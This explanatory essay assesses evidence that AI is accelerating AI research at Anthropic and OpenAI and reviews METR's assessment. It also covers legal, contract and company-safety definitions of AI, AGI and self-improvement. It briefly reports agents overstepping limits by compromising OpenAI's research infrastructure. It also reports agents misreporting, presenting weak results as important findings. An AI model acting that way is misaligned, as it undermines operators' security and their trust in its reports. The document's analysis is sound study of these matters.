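Tests with a fixed task avoid this problem. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These results are clear evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of optimization. They do not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already optimized the company's real training code.

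In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak model's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

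The measurement most relevant to autonomy is how well models choose the next step in research. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestions were judged better in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

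The researchers had made a poor choice in all 129 cases, so the 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement than they do. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark report a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that researchers go astray at one decision in ten. The model would then win in about 24% of all cases:

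0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

A model with this record could still be very useful as a second opinion, particularly if researchers can tell when they are stuck, but it would do badly if it made every decision itself. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models were tested on the same cases with the same type of judge.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's main figure is the ratio of its agents' running time to human working time. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each in a workday reaches that ratio. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

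This ratio measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding an important bug. It is also an average, and use varied widely across the organization. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The typical researcher may therefore have had far fewer agents running than the average.

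OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a short correction or a complete change of plan, which would imply very different levels of autonomy.

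OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found increases in every category, including monitoring training runs and giving technical help. Over the year, researchers posted less in an internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power, which could explain part of the increase.

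OpenAI does not conclude from these figures that research as a whole has sped up by the same amount. People still set research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to continue. In July they shut down the computing service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, then restored the service with tighter restrictions. The post is therefore good evidence of feedback, but by OpenAI's account the process is not fully autonomous.

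### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

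The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

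METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. At 80%, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and took no payment from Anthropic, so its conclusions deserve more weight than the company's own statements. But readers still have to rely partly on METR's judgement.

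Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. The argument can be followed with simple numbers:

1. Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year.
2. To raise the total from two units to four while training runs grow as before, algorithms have to contribute three units. Algorithmic progress must therefore triple.
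3. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, it grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra allows for uncertainty in the second step and gets a range of about fourfold to ninefold. She then raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now informally report.

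The estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. If that figure is METR's 1.4 instead of 2, the total has to rise only from 2 to 2.8 units. Algorithms must then contribute 1.8 units, and 1.8² is about 3.2. Staff reports are not accurate enough to distinguish between 3 and 10, because people judge their own productivity badly.

It is also unclear whether progress will keep speeding up. A doubled pace could be the first step of an acceleration or a single jump to a new steady rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Favaro and Clark had already reported in June that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts "full RSI" less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the feedback is strong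 enough to keep accelerating progress, which cannot be established from one year of faster growth in which other inputs also grew.

### OpenAI's falling loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, pretraining loss. This is the average penalty a language model receives, after the first stage of training, for its predictions of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress, and gives OpenAI's results on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

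Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text rises by about 2% a year at the first rate and about 17% a year at the second.

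This is a large change in a measure that is harder to game than most benchmarks, but it does not show what caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, offers an explanation that does not require AI to have done the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, people did much of the work earlier and its results arrived together. The timing fits this explanation well. Another year of equally fast progress would be harder to explain this way, because the backlog should be gone by then.

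Pachocki's expectations are also a reason for caution. He thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so the main effect would be in the future.

The measure also misses much of what makes recent models useful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. A feedback loop could therefore improve models a great deal without affecting the loss, or lower the loss without making AI better at research.

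### Research without a score to raise

Most tasks that AI does well have a number to improve, such as running time or the share of a gap that remains, but research also involves deciding which number matters.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this more open-ended research. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional credits for experiments. The two papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

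The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as important findings. They went through dozens of rounds of AI review, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The study scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

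Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own programming tool to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, and nearly all of them occurred again. Newer models have come out since, so the study is better evidence of what the engineering figures leave out than of the limits of AI in December 2026.

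Favaro and Clark anticipated this kind of result. They argue that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does nearly all of that work, each researcher can direct much more of it, even if Claude never learns to choose good problems. This argument reasonably supports the claim that AI speeds up research, but it is no reason to expect a system that can replace the researchers. The agents also had trouble abandoning a failing approach, which suggests that routine progress requires judgement too.

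The two kinds of evidence are compatible because METR measured a company in which people choose the projects and AI does much of the work, while Kirgis and colleagues asked AI to do both.

### Objections to the term and the figures

Critics often complain that RSI is marketing. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic published its June essay while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost a trillion dollars. A company that seems close to building self-improving machines is an attractive investment, even when it describes them as dangerous. Companies also choose which successes to mention and where. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page technical document does not mention this.

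A commercial motive does not make a claim false, and METR's findings broadly support Anthropic's. In one case, Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was making its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. If Anthropic had only wanted to impress investors, it could have published the stronger wording. But a factor of two also matters under its own safety policy, so it had a reason to stay below that number. Commercial interests can therefore distort such figures in either direction.

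A second objection is that producing more code is not the same as making progress. Anthropic accepts this, and the only dispute is over how much to discount the figure. Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that an eightfold rise in code implies at least a doubling of researchers' productivity. The result depends on how much code contributes to research output. In a simplified version of the argument, if code's share is a third, meaning that output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If the share is a tenth, output rises by only 23%.

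The quality of the code also matters. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic's figure is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts only code the company merged. But merging becomes a weaker sign of quality as Claude reviews more of the code it writes.

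The writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the word "self" because no single self does the improving. The companies' examples support this. An earlier version of GPT-5.3-Codex helped to train the finished model, and engineers decided how to use that version. When GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model, it improved neither itself nor its successor. At Anthropic, what improves is arguably the whole organization, including its people, computers and several generations of Claude.

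The objection is right about the word but does not refute the economic claims. A loop can accelerate whether or not its parts belong to one system, and Clark's prosaic version is explicitly about laboratories. The word is harmful because it suggests a single agent with a plan to improve itself and obscures the people who set the goals and approve the results. For the autonomy sense, writers can easily meet the objection by referring to an AI system that builds its successor, as Favaro and Clark do.

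### Which sense the evidence supports

The evidence for feedback is strong, and METR's assessment makes it likely that feedback has sped up progress at Anthropic. The published figures do not show that this acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue if labour and computing power stopped growing. They also do not describe a model that redesigns its own code the way a seed AI would.

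| Evidence | Sense it supports | Why it does not support a stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex helped with its own development | Feedback | Engineers directed the work |
| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code, 8 times as much per engineer | Feedback | Lines of code do not measure progress |
| Anthropic: 52-fold speedup | Feedback, indirectly | People set the task and the test |
| Anthropic: 64% on the next research step | None directly, though the skill matters for autonomy | The researcher had chosen badly in every case |
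| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Feedback | Running time is not output, and people often had to intervene |
| METR: progress at Anthropic about twice as fast | Feedback, and possibly acceleration | Other inputs were growing, and the pace may not keep rising |
| Cotra, Denain and Cunningham: loss falling seven times as fast | None by itself | Delayed human research could explain it |
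| Kirgis and colleagues: engineering done, both papers rejected | Feedback, and evidence against autonomy for the models tested | The agents could not judge or redirect their own research |

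## Definitions in laws, contracts and company safety rules

When a law, contract or safety policy uses a term like "AI" or "recursive self-improvement", someone must be able to decide whether the term applies in a particular case. If a system counts as AI, for example, its maker may have to test it, document it or withdraw it. Outside such documents, people can argue for years about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because their answers usually have no practical consequences. "AI" works well enough in conversation as long as everyone has similar examples in mind, but a legal definition has to settle the doubtful cases, which are more likely to end up in court than a clear case like ChatGPT.

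Some laws avoid the problem by setting thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and a California law of 2025 sets the threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶. Such thresholds are easy to apply, but they don't measure what a model can do. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers can match a model just above the California threshold two years later with a ninth of the computation, which puts the new model well below the threshold.

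Laws about AI in general still need a definition in words. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft and others found that AI researchers favoured definitions based on what a system technically does, while policy documents tended to compare systems with human thinking or behaviour. A US defence law of 2018, for example, includes systems "designed to think or act like a human". Krafft and colleagues warned that human comparisons fit imagined future machines better than systems already in use, so rules based on such comparisons could miss programs that were making decisions about people. The main legal definitions have since followed the researchers' approach, and none of the three below mentions human intelligence.

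### What each clause does

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress used nearly the same sentence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and added a second, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces in part. Under that second sentence, AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive their environments, "abstract such perceptions into models" by automated analysis, and use those models to formulate options.

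In 2023 the OECD revised its wording, mainly because of generative AI, and explained each change:

- "Human-defined" objectives became "explicit or implicit" ones. Nobody programs ChatGPT's objectives directly, since it acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.
- The system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", where before it simply made them.
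- "Content" joined the list of outputs, although the OECD regards text and images as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision.
- "Physical" replaced "real", because virtual environments are real too.
- "Adaptiveness" now appears beside autonomy, for systems that keep changing after deployment, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

The EU's AI Act uses most of the revised wording in its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements.

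| Clause in the AI Act | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Hardware and software | Procedures that people carry out themselves |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some output that nobody controls by hand | Fully manual tools |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because of the word "may" | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal, whether coded or learned | Hardly any software |
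| "infers [...] how to generate outputs" | Machine learning, or reasoning from encoded knowledge | Programs that only carry out rules people wrote |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | An output of roughly this kind | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Some effect on the surroundings | Very little |

The boundary therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers", which the OECD and the Commission explain differently. In the OECD's explanation, a system infers while in use, when it passes an input through a model to compute an output, as an image classifier does with the pixels of a photograph. The Commission applies "infers how to" to the building phase, when developers use an AI technique to produce the system. On the Commission's reading, two programs with identical outputs could differ in legal status because a programmer set the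 threshold in one and training set it in the other.

### A formula, a spam filter and a language model

Suppose a shop forecasts next month's sales with a spreadsheet formula that averages the last twelve months, and orders stock accordingly. The formula runs on a machine, serves a goal that a person set, makes a prediction and affects what is on the shelves. The OECD's 2019 definition, read literally, covers this formula. The second sentence of the US definition probably excludes it, because a person chose the formula and no automated analysis built a model. But a court could read that sentence as describing typical AI systems, not as setting a condition.

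| System | OECD, 2019 | US statute, 2020 | OECD, 2023 | EU, as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet average | Yes, read literally | Probably not | Depends on whether an average is a "model" | No |
| Learned spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large language model | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The Commission excludes standard spreadsheet software without AI functions and forecasts that only predict an average. It gives a spam filter trained on labelled messages as an example of an AI system, and mentions language models that learn to predict the next piece of text. The older wording fits language models less well. A court would probably accept next-word prediction as an objective that people defined, but that is a strained description of everything a chatbot does.

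### Where the boundary is unclear

The first difficulty is whether programs made of hand-written rules count as AI. The AI Act's recitals, its explanatory introduction, exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". But they include systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, and the Commission's guidelines count early medical expert systems among these. MYCIN, one such early system, seems to fit both descriptions, because people wrote all its rules. One way to reconcile the two passages is that MYCIN combined its rules to reach conclusions about a patient that nobody had written down, whereas a spam filter with one rule about the word "prize" only applies that rule. However, the guidelines also refer to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems that count as AI.

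The guidelines exclude chess programs that search ahead and score positions by hand-written criteria, classing them as "classical heuristic" systems. Deep Blue, a standard textbook example of symbolic AI, worked largely in this way, so it would probably not count as AI under the guidelines. The guidelines are not quite consistent here either, since they list search among the techniques that do count.

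The definition is hardest to apply to simple statistical methods. The guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, which are standard ways of fitting a formula to data, because these do not go beyond "basic data processing". One sign of basic data processing is that people have used a system in an established way for many years. This makes the AI effect something like a legal test, because a method becomes less likely to count as AI the longer people have used it. A spam filter that counts words is about as simple as logistic regression and is also decades old. The Commission's spam filter example doesn't specify a method, so a company with this kind of filter could argue either that it counts as AI or that it doesn't.

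Even a neural network can fall outside the definition because of how it is used. For example, a weather service might train one to approximate cloud physics so that its simulation runs faster. The Commission excludes such a model on the grounds that it only speeds up an established method.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also notes that most AI systems will not be subject to any requirements under the Act. Requirements apply only if a system counts as AI and also falls into a regulated category, such as prohibited or high-risk.

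### When it pays to be AI, and when it doesn't

When rules attach duties to AI systems, a lot of money depends on the definition of AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) mentions fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses, and describes heavy lobbying over the wording. A bank that scores loan applicants by logistic regression has a reason to tell a regulator that its program is ordinary statistics, even though its marketing department may prefer to call it AI.

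US authorities have penalized companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser that had told the public it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia did not have the abilities it claimed. Delphia agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

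The SEC did not need a definition of AI for this, because Delphia had described a particular process that it had not carried out. A vaguer claim would be harder to prosecute. If a company says only that its product is "powered by AI", a single learned filter in it could make the claim true under any of the definitions above.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renames AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) in federal agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The order defines the new term using the statutory definition of AI from 2020, which an order of January 2025 had also used for "artificial intelligence"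 (Federal Register, 2025).

The reasons given for the change apply to only a small part of that category. In a passage that Giella quotes, the order describes "today's frontier systems" as doing much more than imitating or automating separate aspects of human intelligence. That reasonably describes the best language models, but the statutory definition also covers a learned spam filter and a thermostat that adjusts to its owner's habits. The federal government's term for these is now "Super Intelligence" as well.

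Researchers already used "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted a week before the order that Trump was taking over "an existing term of art". The meaning of "AGI" loosened gradually, whereas the order removes the requirement of superhuman ability from "superintelligence" in one step. People who worry about superhuman ability are left with a word that officials apply to systems of any ability.

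The overlap affects a current political debate. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a plan by leading progressives in Congress to prohibit superintelligence. They clearly did not mean ordinary software such as spam filters. A bill can define its own terms, so a court could probably interpret the ban correctly, but voters may well be confused if they hear that the government funds Super Intelligence for schools and that a senator wants to ban superintelligence.

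Other officials have refused to adopt the new name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence, which would preserve something like the older sense. Giella found that even in an Energy Department announcement about advancing "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names.

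The linguist Tony Thorne asks whether such labels should come from consensus or decree (Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*). A decree can control what agencies print, but it has much less control over what readers understand. The order would have more effect if Congress changed the statute. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Until Congress acts, a company that works for both California and the federal government may need two words for the same software in its compliance documents.

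### AGI as a contract term

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but for several years a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built it. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, which began in 2019, gave it rights to OpenAI's technology except AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI. The stated purpose of the exclusion was to prevent one investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI wanted to benefit everyone.

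This gave the decision to one of the two parties, which stood to gain from deciding that AGI had been reached. The board would also have had wide discretion in applying the definition in OpenAI's charter, with its test of "most economically valuable work". The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test in 2023, which defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. Profit is easier to measure than the charter's test, but it doesn't have much to do with generality, since a very profitable advertising system might qualify while a brilliant scientific system that lost money would not.

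In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and now include models built after AGI. The panel's verdict would still affect how long Microsoft had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and what share of revenue OpenAI paid to Microsoft.

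A further revision in April 2026 made the revenue payments independent of technical progress, set them to end in 2030 and capped their total. The companies had first tried to make the definition measurable, then tried to find a neutral judge, and finally replaced the concept with dates and sums of money. The change also lowered the stakes when Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" that September, because declaring AGI no longer had contractual consequences.

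### Company thresholds for self-improvement

AI companies have written self-improvement into their own safety rules. The rules name levels of ability, called thresholds, at which a company should have stronger protections in place. The 2025 versions of three companies' frameworks set these:

| Framework | One threshold | Another threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | The model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research |
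| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | The model can cause about two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

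OpenAI treats either of two signs as enough to show that a model has crossed its higher threshold. One is an agent that does research better than human scientists. The other is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time to develop that it would have taken in 2024. A laboratory could reach that speed while people still chose every project. OpenAI therefore defines recursive self-improvement in the autonomy sense but would accept evidence of acceleration. An AI system that built its successor unaided, but slowly and no better than people could, might show neither sign.

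Anthropic's higher threshold is a 1,000-fold increase in one year in the effective computing power behind the best models, a measure that combines actual computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The company estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35 = 1,225, which it rounded to 1,000. Someone still has to judge how much of any increase is due to AI and how much to extra chips or staff. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast compares it with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in those months was already faster than the average from 2018 to 2024, the company is closer to its threshold than 1.9 suggests, or past it.

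Google DeepMind's second threshold includes a condition on cost, which the other two lack. A system that could replace a research team at ten times the team's cost would not cross it. The condition makes sense for predicting what a company would do. But the price of running a model can fall quickly, so a system could cross the threshold without becoming more capable.

### A disputed threshold

It is hard to show that a model is below such a line. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the report that May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

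Much of the dispute was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. One of METR's criticisms was the small sample, which is a serious problem when the aim is to rule something out. If 15 randomly chosen employees answered and none thought the model could replace a researcher, the share of all staff who think so could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

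METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. METR thought AI could speed up research substantially before then, and that this could contribute to the same danger. A threshold based on autonomy can miss the risk from acceleration.

METR was willing to accept Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. With only the original report, it would probably have disagreed. This is awkward for a safety rule, which should inform the decision before a release. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

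### Self-improvement in proposed laws

Lawmakers have also begun to write self-improvement into definitions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would define artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed human performance in most domains, and could change or enhance "its own functions" in ways that get round human control.

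The second characteristic is a lower standard than most researchers use, since a system that only matches people in most domains is closer to what they call AGI. The third comes from the older idea of a program that rewrites itself. In 2026, Anthropic described recursive self-improvement as a model designing and training a separate successor. A model that does this may not have changed its own functions, so its developer could argue that the definition does not apply, even if the successor were far more capable and nobody had supervised the work.
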